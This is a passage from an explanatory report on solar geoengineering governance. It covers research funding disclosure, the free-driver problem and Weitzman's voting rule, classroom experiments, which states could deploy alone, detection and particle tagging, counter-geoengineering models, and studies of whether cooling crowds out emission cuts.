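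That is weak reassurance when so much is secret. Only two of the 24 philanthropic funders in Sanborn and Sapinski's study, Quadrature and Open Philanthropy, published the amounts they gave. If a line of research stops, outsiders cannot tell whether it failed or the donor disliked the results. Stardust's incomplete disclosure of its payments to universities is more serious. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* reports that the company has relationships with over two dozen organisations and supports at least some of the researchers, but has not disclosed the full details. Governments may later want those same researchers to evaluate the company's particle.

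Full disclosure of grants and contracts would be the easiest remedy, and Quadrature's published grants show that a large private donor can do it. Patents are harder to address. The National Academies recommended that research rules cover intellectual property so that information stays shared. One option is a patent pledge, a public promise to license a patent freely or not to enforce it. Patent owners must publish their inventions, but they also get exclusive rights for about twenty years. Stardust's investors are paying largely for those rights, so a pledge would remove much of their reason to invest.

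Public funding lets officials attach conditions and publish the results. ARIA's £56.8 million programme funds governance research as well as science, as its *Who decides?* (2026) explains. But Britain accounts for about 94% of the government money committed from 2026 onwards, and the United States for less than $400,000, so a change in British policy could leave the field dependent on private donors again. Public funding also does not remove every conflict of interest, because a government that pays for the research may want to use the technology.

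## Would one state act alone?

A government that had built or bought a working system would have to choose between starting alone and waiting for others to agree. A simple economic model predicts that some government would start alone. Josh Horton and others who study the politics of SAI think the model leaves out most of what would hold a government back.

### The free driver

Cutting emissions is expensive for the country that does it and benefits everyone, so each government has a reason to leave the effort to others. Economists call this free riding, and it leads to too few cuts. SAI has the opposite problem because it is so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling could supply all of it, and everyone else would have to live with the result. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman named that country the free driver in 2012. Weitzman (2012) modeled the idea in *A Voting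 Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*.

In Weitzman's model, every country has a preferred amount of cooling and is worse off if the world gets more or less. Weitzman treats the direct cost of cooling as zero, so the country that wants the most will keep adding cooling until the total reaches its preferred level. The other countries have no reason to add any, and Weitzman assumes that they cannot easily cancel cooling that another country has produced, so the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for the whole world.

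The free driver wants a cooler world than the other states do, and it can want this without being mistaken about anything. A separate problem arises when states want the same thing but judge the risks differently.

Weitzman concluded that every country except the free driver would be a "big-time loser". That is true compared with somewhat less cooling, but some of those countries may still be better off than with no cooling at all, depending on how far apart their preferences are.

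### A vote that would find the best level

Suppose each degree of cooling below a country's preferred level costs it *a*, and each degree above costs it *b*. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of people who want cooling of *y* or less. If the world goes slightly beyond *y*, those people each lose at the rate *b*, while the remaining 1 − *F*(*y*) each gain at the rate *a*. The average loss therefore changes at this rate:

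*bF*(*y*) − *a*(1 − *F*(*y*)) = (*a* + *b*)*F*(*y*) − *a*

The rate is negative while *F*(*y*) is below *a*/(*a* + *b*), so more cooling helps on balance until *F*(*y*) reaches that share and does net harm above it. Total loss is therefore smallest at the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile, the lowest level of cooling at which at least that share of people want no more.

Weitzman showed that a vote can reach the same level. He writes θ for the relative weight of too much cooling, which is *b*/(*a* + *b*) in this notation. Under his rule, any increase in cooling needs the support of at least a share θ of the voters, and any decrease needs at least 1 − θ. At the best level, no more than θ want an increase and no more than 1 − θ want a decrease, so neither proposal can pass, apart from exact ties.

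Take five countries of equal size that want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling, and let too much be three times as bad as too little (*a* = 1, *b* = 3). Then θ is 75%, and the totals are:

| Cooling | Total loss | Countries wanting more | Countries wanting less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 3.0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2°C | 2.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5°C | 3.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8°C | 5.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5°C | 13.5 | 0 | 4 |

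From a starting point of zero, four of the five countries (80%) would vote for 0.2°C, so the proposal passes. Only three (60%) want to go further, which is too few. One country wants to go back to zero, but it has only 20% of the votes and needs 25%. The outcome is therefore 0.2°C, the best level. A free driver would have imposed 1.5°C, causing nearly five times the loss.

In this example, the free driver is also much worse than no cooling. But if the five countries wanted 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5°C of cooling, a free driver would cause a loss of 3.0, against 6.5 with no cooling. The harm a free driver does depends heavily on how much governments disagree, and nobody has good evidence on that.

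The voting rule has two advantages. Countries do not have to agree on how to share the cost, the issue that usually blocks agreements on emissions. They also gain nothing by exaggerating how much cooling they want. If the country that wants 0.5°C claimed to want 2°C, the vote would still stop at 0.2°C.

Weitzman chose the three-to-one weighting "somewhat arbitrarily", to make his proposal concrete. In *Thinking about SG*, Weitzman (2018) would instead require a two-thirds majority if too much cooling is twice as bad as too little, and a four-fifths majority if it is four times as bad. He suggests a World Climate Assembly in which each country's votes might be proportional to its population. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so together they could block any increase in cooling or force a reduction.

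The result also depends on strong assumptions. Every country must have the same *a* and *b*, so a country that could lose its monsoon counts for no more per person than one that would be barely affected. The rule lets a quarter of the votes cut the cooling at any speed, although a sudden cut from a high level would cause termination shock. Weitzman called the proposal naive. States have very rarely agreed to be bound by international votes, and he admitted he had no good explanation for why they would do so here.

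### Students as free drivers

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested the free-driver prediction on students in Bologna. Teams of two represented countries and had to agree on every decision. Each team had an ideal total of 2, 6 or 10 units for its group, and all teams knew each other's ideals. In each round, a team received 150 tokens and could produce up to 15 units at 4 tokens each. It then lost 10 tokens for every unit the group's total was above or below the team's ideal. The instructions did not mention the climate.

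A group of six teams, two with each ideal, earns the most when the total is 6. But a team that wants 10 can spend 4 tokens on another unit to avoid a loss of 10, so theory predicts a total of 10. When nobody could cancel another team's units, the average total was 9.8, and the teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of it. Groups earned 82% of the maximum, slightly below the 87% that theory predicted.

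The 82% figure overstates how well the students did, because most of those earnings were tokens that every team received at the start. A group would have earned 716 tokens a round at the best level of cooling and 540 with no cooling. At 82% of the maximum, the students earned about 587, so free driving left them better off than no cooling but wasted roughly three quarters of the possible gain.

That ranking depends on the payoffs, which made too much geoengineering exactly as bad as too little. With Weitzman's three-to-one weighting, the best total would have been 2, and a total of 10 would have left the group with only 140 tokens. The result for groups of six is also based on only six groups, though each played 15 rounds.

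Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, ran several versions of the game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. The students played as individuals in groups of three, each with a different ideal. They could not talk to each other, and the groups changed every round. In the basic version the average total was 10.01, again far above the best level of 6.

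The free driver supplied only 6.4 of those units. The player who wanted 6 added 2.4, and the player who wanted 2 added 1.2, though in theory both should have produced nothing. Given what the others did, 6.4 was almost exactly the free driver's best choice. The total matched the theory, but the split among the players did not. If governments behaved the same way, the one that wanted the most cooling could deploy less than it wanted, and the world could still end up with too much cooling.

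Groups whose members started with unequal numbers of tokens produced slightly less, 9.15 units. In another version, only the largest single contribution counted, which is more like one country running one programme. Free drivers in this version produced an average of 9.1 units, much closer to what the theory predicts. The average outcome was 9.5 units, but group members contributed about six more units that had no effect on it.

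One remedy is to pay the free driver to hold back. *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) added binding offers to the Bologna game. In theory, these could bring a group to the best level, but the improvement was modest. Teams made plenty of offers, but many would not have left both sides better off, and no one accepted some of the good ones. Even with a simplified menu of offers, payments happened only 48% of the time when two teams played and 28% in groups of six.

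These experiments are good evidence that people follow the free driver's incentives when they have them, but they provide no evidence that governments have those incentives, because students who overproduced did not risk sanctions or an attack.

### Ten states, or two

Weitzman wrote that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could cool the planet "if unopposed". Horton and colleagues ask who could do it against opposition. They consider a planetary, large-scale, uninterrupted and speedy (PLUS) deployment that would cool the world by 1°C by mid-century. They do not think this would be sensible, but they study it because some influential commentators have proposed something similar.

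A PLUS deployment would need from under a hundred to several hundred specialised aircraft, and secure airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Only states with a major aircraft or engine manufacturer could build such a fleet, which leaves the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. Six of them already have suitable bases. Germany, Japan and Canada do not, and India may be close enough to the equator to manage.

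Private firms could not easily get around this limit. Aerospace companies depend so heavily on government orders that they would not build the fleet against their government's wishes.

The list may be too long. Horton (2025) announced the study on a mailing list in *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering*. Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University replied that he would have left out Canada, India and Brazil, because engines are harder to develop than airframes and harder to buy from a country that does not want to sell them. Wake Smith, who co-wrote the study, agreed that fewer countries can make the engines and said that an earlier draft had made this distinction.

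If Iris Aero's IR-1 works with its off-the-shelf engine, a country without a large aerospace industry might be able to deploy alone. It would still need an engine supplier whose government allowed the sale.

Horton and colleagues find that only the United States and China could continue deployment while other states tried to stop them. In 2023, adjusted for price differences between countries, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion, the United States' about $27 trillion and India's, the third largest, about $13 trillion. The United States spent $916 billion on defence, China $269 billion and Russia $109 billion.

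They use India to show what a weaker state would face. Its large pharmaceutical industry imports many of its ingredients from China, which could cut them off with little harm to itself. Its armed forces need Russian spare parts, and Russia increasingly depends on China. Its digital infrastructure is vulnerable to cyberattack. If both superpowers objected, India would almost certainly have to give up deployment.

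If both superpowers approved, no other country could stop the deployment. If they disagreed, Horton and colleagues think nobody can predict the outcome, though the dispute could be dangerous.

### What the Cold War cases show

To check this reasoning, they look at three Cold War disputes over activities that could have damaged areas shared by all countries.

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted scientific research in Antarctica to continue. Argentina, Chile and Australia, worried about their territorial claims, resisted the compromise that would allow it. They gave way under American pressure once the Soviets had tacitly agreed, and the research continued.

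In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign but eventually moved their tests underground.

In Project West Ford, the United States planned to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. The Soviets threatened to destroy the experiment but did not do so when the Americans went ahead. The first attempt failed in 1961, and a second succeeded in 1963. Both sides later accepted a French compromise that required states to consult others before such experiments but gave nobody a veto.

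The cases broadly fit the argument, but two of them are less reassuring than Horton and colleagues suggest. France announced in 1974 that it would move its nuclear tests underground, and China did the same with its tests in 1980, 11 and 17 years after the superpowers had agreed on a ban. The PLUS scenario cools the planet by about half a degree per decade, so a state that held out that long could do much of what it intended. In West Ford, a superpower acted alone over its rival's objections and faced few consequences. But the needles weighed only tens of kilograms, so the Soviets had much less reason to retaliate than a country whose climate was being changed would. Horton and colleagues present the cases only as initial support.

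The study's finding that only two states could act alone applies to a large and rapid deployment. The most important exception is a deployment that starts small. A country could release enough aerosol to measurably affect the whole stratosphere, but little enough to claim that it was causing no significant harm abroad. Horton and colleagues think all ten states could begin this way, and that the superpowers might not care enough to stop them. Once a programme existed, other governments might change their positions, for or against further deployment. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation would therefore have good reason to start small.

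### What a government would gain

A state that could act alone might still prefer partners. Horton argued in SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (2024) that the benefits of cooling would take years to arrive, remain uncertain and be shared with the whole world, while the penalties for acting alone, from sanctions to possible military strikes, would come quickly and fall on the deploying state. He thought a powerful country that wanted SAI would therefore be more likely to form a coalition or seek a global agreement.

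This is a good reason to doubt that a government would surprise the world with a large programme, but a weaker reason to doubt a small start, which might provoke no serious penalty. A coalition could also consist of a few strong states that ignored everyone else. Excluded countries would then object for much the same reasons as they would to a single free driver.

Game theorists have not shown that such a coalition would hold. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, point out that an earlier model found large, stable coalitions only by assuming that countries outside them could not deploy, which rules out a free driver. In their own model, the countries a free driver would harm have an extra reason to cut emissions, because the free driver wants less cooling when emissions are lower.

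Some people go further than Horton and argue that effective cooling needs cooperation, because a rival programme could upset the balance of haze between the hemispheres. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, accept that the best outcomes would require trust and lasting institutions, but point out that cooperation is not physically necessary. A state with enough aircraft and bases could inject aerosol in one hemisphere without anyone's help, even though the result might be terrible for many other countries.

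Möller and Young think researchers should start from rivalry between states rather than treat rogue deployment as an exception. They cite a British security think tank that suggested Russia might use SAI for disruption. In American congressional hearings, members have often asked whether rival powers are working on the technology, but have not asked how it could help with climate change. These examples are evidence of how security officials and politicians think, but they fall well short of showing that any state plans to deploy SAI.

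Prestige could be another motive. *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* (Horton, 2026) argues that SAI could signal a country's power if the programme were conspicuous and few other countries could match it. Governments might then deploy more SAI than their climate goals required, or compete in "prestige races".

The prestige motive weakens Horton's earlier argument about costs and benefits, because prestige could come at once and go only to the deploying state, whereas a cooler climate would arrive slowly and benefit everyone. It would also make the free-driver problem worse, since a government seeking status might want more cooling than its estimated climate losses would suggest. Prestige might instead lead a government to seek partners, because leading a coalition can also bring status, and a programme that most of the world condemned might bring very little.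 No state has yet pursued SAI for prestige, so Horton proposes this motive as a possibility for researchers to study.

### What evidence would help

The most useful missing fact is how much cooling each government would want. If the states capable of deployment wanted similar amounts, a free driver would do little damage and an agreement would be easier to reach. Weitzman's warning would be much more serious if they wanted very different amounts.

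*Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality* estimates how incomes would change if SAI cooled the planet as fast as very high emissions would otherwise have warmed it. Global income rises substantially in these estimates, mainly because warmer developing countries grow faster. The size of the effect varies with the statistical model. The results are only indirect evidence of whether a state would act alone, because they do not show what any government has asked for.

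If they are roughly right, most of the countries with the strongest reason to want extra cooling could not build the fleet and would have to persuade a capable state to act for them. India is the obvious exception, a hot country that Horton and colleagues include in their ten, but MacMartin would remove it and two others because of the engines. Whether India could make or buy a suitable engine may therefore matter more than whether it could afford the programme.

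The wishes of the two strongest states are even less clear. Horton and colleagues reported in 2025 that neither the United States nor China had an official position on SAI, and that policymakers in both countries seemed to know little about it.

Researchers would also need to know whether other governments would impose the penalties Horton expects. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, so a government might threaten them and then back down, as the Soviets did over West Ford. Laboratory games could test part of this cheaply by letting players pay to punish a free driver and by making some players much stronger than others. Past sanctions over other cross-border harms would be better evidence, especially cases in which the offender was a major trading partner and the damage was hard to prove.

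## Could other states detect it and stop it?

Other governments can restrain a free driver only if they know what it is doing. They would have to spot the aircraft or balloons, measure the aerosol, and show that it had changed the climate. Spotting a large fleet should be fairly easy, but proving an effect on the climate could take a decade or more.

### Spotting the fleet

Cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 1,800 flights a day, which would be hard to hide. *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (Smith, Alberola and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways civilians in an uninvolved country could discover a secret programme. Satellites that already monitor sulfur from individual sources on the ground could detect the sulfur dioxide plumes shortly after release, and observers could see the aircraft. The paper concludes that a programme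 would become visible long before it was large enough to affect another country's climate.

Volcanoes also put sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, but usually in one burst from a known place. New plumes that appeared every day along flight paths would be hard to confuse with an eruption.

Small releases could escape notice. Smith and colleagues accept that scientists could easily run small experiments in secret, and Stardust's unannounced tests in Israel suggest they are right. A serious outdoor experiment would not need much gas; one described in Reflective's *Supplementary methods* would release about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide per flight. A proposed satellite instrument that measures infrared light from the edge of the atmosphere might detect a few tonnes to a few tens of tonnes within days, but that estimate comes entirely from simulations. Reflective still lists the smallest injection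 that existing instruments can detect as a question for its research programme.

Satellites that measure sulfur dioxide would not detect a release of solid particles, such as Stardust's silica spheres, so observers would have to rely on sighting the aircraft and measuring the haze.

### Measuring the haze

Lidar measures the height and density of a stratospheric aerosol layer by sending a laser pulse into it and recording the light that comes back. Aircraft and balloons can collect particles for chemical analysis. Solar occultation satellites measure how much sunlight the aerosol removes when the Sun rises or sets behind the edge of the atmosphere.

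Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, estimate that solar occultation is accurate to about 5% and can detect a haze that dims direct sunlight by 0.01–0.1%, against a natural background of about 0.1%. One system would cost $150–300 million. Measuring the change in the planet's energy balance directly is much harder, because a satellite must detect a small difference in a large and variable flow of radiation. They estimate that the change would have to reach at least 0.7 watts per square metre to be detectable, which would take about 5 million tonnes of the solid particles they favour. Other governments could therefore measure the haze well before they could measure its effect on the energy balance.

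Sulfate from volcanoes is chemically the same as sulfate released by aircraft. But haze from an eruption fades within a few years, while a programme keeps replenishing its haze, so the two should become easier to tell apart over time. A large eruption during a programme would make them harder to distinguish, because a state could increase its injections and blame the volcano for the extra haze.

The haze also does not show who released it. According to Yahav and colleagues, winds blend aerosol from different sources within weeks, and ordinary measurements then cannot separate one country's contribution from another's.

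### Proving that it changed the climate

*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) calculated that a one-year test with a forcing of −0.5 watts per square metre would cool the surface by 0.25°C, which an ideal network of thermometers could detect. That early estimate looks optimistic, because even the cooling from Pinatubo's eruption was hard to measure, though its haze at its peak reflected several times as much sunlight as the test would.

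Regional effects are harder to establish than the global average. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) asked how soon climate records could show which kind of programme was running. They used three simulations of each of five programmes, which all started in 2035 and aimed for the same global temperature but injected sulfur at different latitudes. They trained a statistical classifier on yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice from two simulations of each programme, then tested it on the third.

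The programmes became distinguishable 8–14 years after deployment, depending on which data the classifier used. In its best year, the classifier identified 13 of the 15 simulations correctly, while guessing would get three right on average. Global temperature alone was almost useless because every programme aimed for the same temperature. Data from any single region worked less well than all the data together, so a country that studied only its own weather would have learned much less.

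A crude programme would be easier to recognise. Petchetti and Visioni cite an earlier study by Dong and colleagues, in which a classifier could tell within about two years which of seven latitudes a state acting alone had used. But the classifiers in both studies identify only where and how the material was injected, which does not establish who injected it. Identification could also take longer in practice, because Petchetti and Visioni trained and tested their classifier on the same climate model, and the real climate may behave differently.

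A government could not use any of this to determine whether SAI had caused a particular drought. It might know about a foreign programme within months and still be unable to prove harm ten years later, so it would have to justify any early response by the deployment itself.

### Gaps in monitoring, and particles with a signature

Participants at a workshop described in the Centre for Future Generations' *International SRM Monitoring and Detection Workshop* warned that budget cuts put some long-running atmospheric records at risk. Without those records, scientists would have a poorer baseline for recognising anything unusual. Participants also worried that armed forces would dominate monitoring if civilian agencies neglected it, which would make the findings harder for other countries to trust. Some objected to building a monitoring system at all, because it might make deployment seem legitimate.

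Replacing or improving the satellites would be slow. Reflective's *Satellite Observational Infrastructure* estimates more than five years from the first large-scale funding to launch, and nobody has yet defined in detail what the instruments must measure. It estimates more than ten years for the finer observations needed to understand how the aerosol behaves. A government that wanted better instruments by the mid-2030s would have to start funding them almost immediately.

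Yahav and colleagues propose marking the particles. Factories would add a different combination of harmless trace elements or isotopes to each batch, so that a laboratory could match a particle from the stratosphere to its production record. Twenty markers, each at one of ten distinguishable levels, would give 10²⁰ possible codes. If factories assigned codes at random to 100 million batches, the chance that at least two would share a code is about (10⁸)² ÷ (2 × 10²⁰), or one in 20,000. Accredited laboratories could catch anyone who copied a public code by checking for a second signature known only to them.

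Under the proposal, states would also agree on limits for the forcing the aerosol produces and measure that forcing to judge compliance. If a country blamed its drought on another's injections, investigators would first check whether the accused had exceeded its limit, which is much easier to determine than what caused the drought. This would protect states from invented accusations, but a country that lost its harvest while everyone kept to their limits would have no claim under the agreement.

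Three of the four authors work for Stardust, and the fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, consults for it. Their scheme needs manufactured solid particles, which Stardust hopes to sell, and would put sulfur dioxide at a disadvantage. They call deployment premature, though Peterson and Nicholson (2025), in *SRM Governance Horizons*, report that Stardust aims to have a deployable system by 2030. The same four argued for measurement again this December in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026).

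The commercial interest is a reason for someone else to test the chemistry, though it does not make the chemistry wrong. The larger weakness is that tags would identify only the states that had agreed to use them. A free driver could use ordinary sulfur, which would also save it the $5 a kilogram that Yahav and colleagues assume for particles. Sampling flights would then find untagged sulfate, and investigators would still have to work out where it came from. Yahav and colleagues acknowledge that the particles alone would not identify who was responsible for a small covert programme.

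### Undoing another country's cooling

Once a government knew who was responsible, it might try to cancel the cooling, which is called counter-geoengineering. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) describes two kinds. A "neutralizing" method would remove or disable the aerosol, for instance by injecting a base to react with the acid droplets, or by making the droplets clump together and fall out sooner. A "countervailing" method would leave the aerosol in place and add something that warms the planet, such as a potent greenhouse gas or specially designed particles. Neither kind existed in 2019. A working version would have to produce enough warming at a reasonable cost.

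Releasing greenhouse gas to offset the aerosol's cooling would be a poor remedy for a country worried about its rainfall. Aerosol has the stronger effect on rainfall, so the two together could restore the old average temperature but leave the world drier than before.

Still, the threat alone might be useful. A free driver that expected its cooling to be cancelled might negotiate instead. Heyen and colleagues tested this idea with a game between two countries that want different amounts of cooling. Each country's loss is

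½*b*(*P* − *T*)² + ½*cg*²

where *P* is the cooling it prefers, *T* is the total, and *g* is its own contribution, which is negative if it warms the planet. They estimate *b* at $17.95 billion and *c* at $8.35 billion per degree squared, and the average preferred cooling at 2.1°C. Unlike Weitzman's free driver, these countries pay for what they deploy, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. Whatever the other country does, each does best by closing *b*/(*b* + *c*), or about 68%, of the gap that remains between the temperature and its own wish.

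Suppose one country wants 4.2°C of cooling and the other wants none. If only cooling is possible, the first supplies 68% of what it wants, about 2.9°C, and the second can do nothing. If the second can also warm the planet, it cancels part of that, the first adds more, and they escalate until the rising cost stops them both. They end with 5.4°C of cooling against 3.7°C of warming. The model gives these losses:

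| Outcome | Net cooling | Loss to the country wanting 4.2°C | Loss to the country wanting none | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country cools alone | 2.9°C | $50 billion | $74 billion | $124 billion |
| Clash | 1.7°C | $176 billion | $82 billion | $258 billion |
| Joint programme | 1.9°C | $52 billion | $35 billion | $87 billion |
| Moratorium | 0°C | $158 billion | $0 | $158 billion |

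Without counter-geoengineering, the free driver refuses a joint programme because acting alone costs it slightly less. With counter-geoengineering, it would lose $176 billion in a clash, so it would accept either agreement. The other country prefers the moratorium, and Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium wins when both agreements are possible and the countries disagree about which is better. The threat therefore restrains the free driver, but the two countries together lose more than if it had acted alone. Under a different assumption about the negotiations, they could have reached the joint programme, the best outcome in the table.

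The result depends mainly on how far apart the two countries' wishes are. With the same estimates of cost and benefit, it changes at roughly these points:

- Below 0.8°C, both countries cool and neither wants to cancel anything.
- Between 0.8 and 1.9°C, they clash.
- Between 1.9 and 3.6°C, they agree on a joint programme, though in nearly all of this range they would have done so without the threat.
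- Above 3.6°C, they agree on a moratorium.

The clash can hurt even the country that gained the ability to counteract the cooling. If the two countries want 2.8°C and 1.4°C, the more cautious one loses about $2.3 billion when the other acts alone and $2.6 billion in a clash. It still warms the planet because that is its best response to the extra cooling, and it rejects the joint programme because it would have to pay half the cost.

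Heyen and colleagues found similar patterns with seven countries. A joint programme had the best prospects when deliberate warming cost about five times as much as cooling. But the model assumes that countries care only about temperature and know what each other wants. The results are a weak argument for building counter-geoengineering as a deterrent, because a modest disagreement is enough to produce the clash in the model.

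Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, is more hopeful about cooperation. In his model, a hot camp and a cold camp can each cool the planet or resist cooling, with warming agents or other means such as sanctions. In his example, the hot camp wants 2°C of cooling and the cold camp wants 1°C of warming. Without an agreement, they deploy 5/3 units of cooling against 4/3 units of warming, and the temperature falls by only a third of a degree. They could get the same result with a ninth of the effort if they agreed on it.

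By Lehmann's formula, that agreement would survive even if each camp gave next period's losses only a fifth of the weight it gave today's. The most stable agreement sets the same temperature that the conflict would have produced, so it avoids the waste of the conflict without making the result any fairer. Lehmann also assumes that everyone can see a breach, and he warns that the incentives would change radically if a state could cheat unnoticed. Good monitoring would therefore help governments keep an agreement as well as detect deployment by outsiders.

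### Force or pressure

A government could also attack the fleet. *Geoengineering wars and atmospheric governance* (Martin and Moore, 2025) argues that unilateral deployment could lead to armed conflict and proposes a treaty to govern it. Möller and Young give reasons to take the danger seriously. National security professionals interviewed for another study readily compared SAI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Climate scientists often say that nobody could use SAI as a weapon, because its effects would spread everywhere and harm the user too, but those other weapons are also hard to confine. A state could coerce others just by threatening to start SAI, or to stop it once they depended on it.

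There is a strong case that pressure short of war would stop any country except the two superpowers, which Horton and colleagues think could defy it. If Smith and colleagues are right about detection, other states would have time to impose sanctions before the climate changed. Yahav and colleagues doubt that one state could sustain a programme politically for decades.

Sanctions and force would both be much less reliable against either superpower. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's airfields could start a war far worse than the cooling. An attack would also become more dangerous as the programme grew, because destroying a fleet that was masking a lot of warming could cause termination shock. A government that meant to use force would therefore do the least climatic damage by striking early, when it had almost no evidence that the programme had harmed anyone.

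### An accusation that nobody can check

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) presents four scenarios set in 2036. In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the accusation. More than 250 policymakers, scientists, campaigners and members of the public helped develop the scenarios, and 22 experts carried out a separate assessment.

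Satellites could show that no large plume had appeared, but they would be of limited help against an accusation about a state's intentions. High-altitude aircraft have other uses, and a small release might be research or the first step of a deployment. The accused state would struggle to prove its innocence, and a rival might not wait for proof. Möller and Young recall that in 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and did not report an attack. A false alarm about SAI would leave far more time for checking, but it could still lead to sanctions or a rival programme.

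The Centre also ran three crisis simulations with university researchers, led by Danielle Young, Möller's co-author. ARIA, which paid for the work, reports that 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners played governments and other actors for two days at a time. Each actor had its own aims and limits on what it could accept. The players could not agree on a framework for governing SAI in any of the simulations. Sovereignty and strategic competition drove the negotiations more than the climate did. Some players exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own country's experiments. Others often ignored the scientists in the room, especially early on, and misinformation went largely unchallenged.

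BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), the programme note for a conference session on the method, describes the simulations as open-ended and designed to study decisions under "non-ideal" conditions. This makes them useful for finding obstacles that a formal model would leave out, such as a delegation that gains from keeping a definition vague. They cannot show how often real negotiations would fail, because the organisers wrote the roles and built today's tensions into them, two days is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and failure had no real consequences for the participants.

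The players representing countries that could not produce or check evidence could not negotiate on equal terms. The Centre for Future Generations therefore recommends independent monitoring, which it considers useful to governments whatever they think of SAI. Governments have built a monitoring system before without first settling their differences. Yahav and colleagues cite the network of more than 300 stations that monitors for nuclear explosions, although the treaty it was built to verify has never entered into force. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests but could not prevent them.

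## Does the prospect of cooling weaken emission cuts?

SAI might do harm before anyone deploys it if people cut emissions less because they expect cooling later. This is one of the non-use campaign's main objections, and it is usually called moral hazard, an insurance term for the carelessness of people who know they are covered. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Gernot Wagner calls the term a misnomer and prefers to say that cooling could crowd out emission cuts.

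Under either name, people make at least four different claims:

- Individuals who hear about cooling make less effort to reduce their own emissions.
- Voters become willing to accept weaker climate policy.
- Governments or companies use the prospect of cooling as an excuse for delay.
- A well-informed planner decides that cheap cooling justifies slower and less costly cuts.

Researchers have mostly tested the claims about individuals and voters, which online experiments can test cheaply. The campaign is more concerned about governments and energy companies, but there is little evidence about them.

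### What people do when they hear about it

Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave German internet users €10 each and let them spend any of it on carbon offsets, at €1 for 50 kg of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read a short text on climate change. One group also read about SAI, including its risks, and another read more about future warming, to check whether a longer text alone made a difference. People who read only the short text bought 4.00 offsets on average, those who read more about warming bought 4.22, and those who read about SAI bought 4.59.

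These differences were not statistically significant. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that reading about SAI added a statistically significant 0.77 offsets, or about 39 kg of carbon dioxide. But some of those factors were attitudes that people reported after reading, such as feeling a moral duty to cut emissions. The text could have changed those attitudes, so adjusting for them can bias the comparison. The researchers also dropped 604 of the 1,262 participants, most of them for finishing in under 12 minutes. The experiment is decent evidence that hearing about SAI does not make people cut emissions less, but weak evidence that it makes them cut more.

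Larger studies have found almost no effect in either direction. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) measured the stated views of 2,284 Americans, their donations to climate charities and their clicks on petition links. They found no significant effect, and a further test supported the conclusion that any effect was negligible. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, by Merk and Wagner, reports a Facebook experiment on about 340,000 people. Posts that mentioned geoengineering generally drew about as much support for an American environmental group as its ordinary climate messages did.

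Only extreme messages made a difference. Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) describes a post that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse" and the architects of Republican climate policy "madmen". Conservatives engaged with the post more and liberals less, though the researchers think this may have more to do with how each group reacted to the ordinary message.

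### What voters say they would accept

*Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,571 Americans on how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on a carbon tax. The tax would start at $15 a ton and cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had read a text about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not. If the text had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in six.

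The gap was 3.5 points and statistically significant after adjustment, but the researchers had adjusted for opinions people gave after reading, including how well they thought the tax would work. The increase came from people with egalitarian or communitarian views.

In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) criticised both earlier studies for these adjustments. They registered their analysis plan in advance and measured all their control variables before anyone read about SAI. Their 2,509 American participants rated eight policies, from fuel-efficiency standards to nuclear power. Reading about SAI had no significant effect on average support, with or without a message about the importance of decarbonisation.

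It did make people slightly less confident (by 0.14 standard deviations) that technology could solve climate change without large emission cuts. There was also weak evidence that support for emission cuts fell among liberals and rose among everyone else. This is roughly the opposite of the 2021 pattern, so neither subgroup result deserves much weight.

Most of these experiments used fairly balanced descriptions of the technology. Antoan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raimi and others in which a very optimistic description, suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more", reduced Americans' support for emission cuts, but a more moderate one did not. A company selling a cooling system, or a politician looking for a cheaper climate policy, would have an incentive to use the optimistic version.

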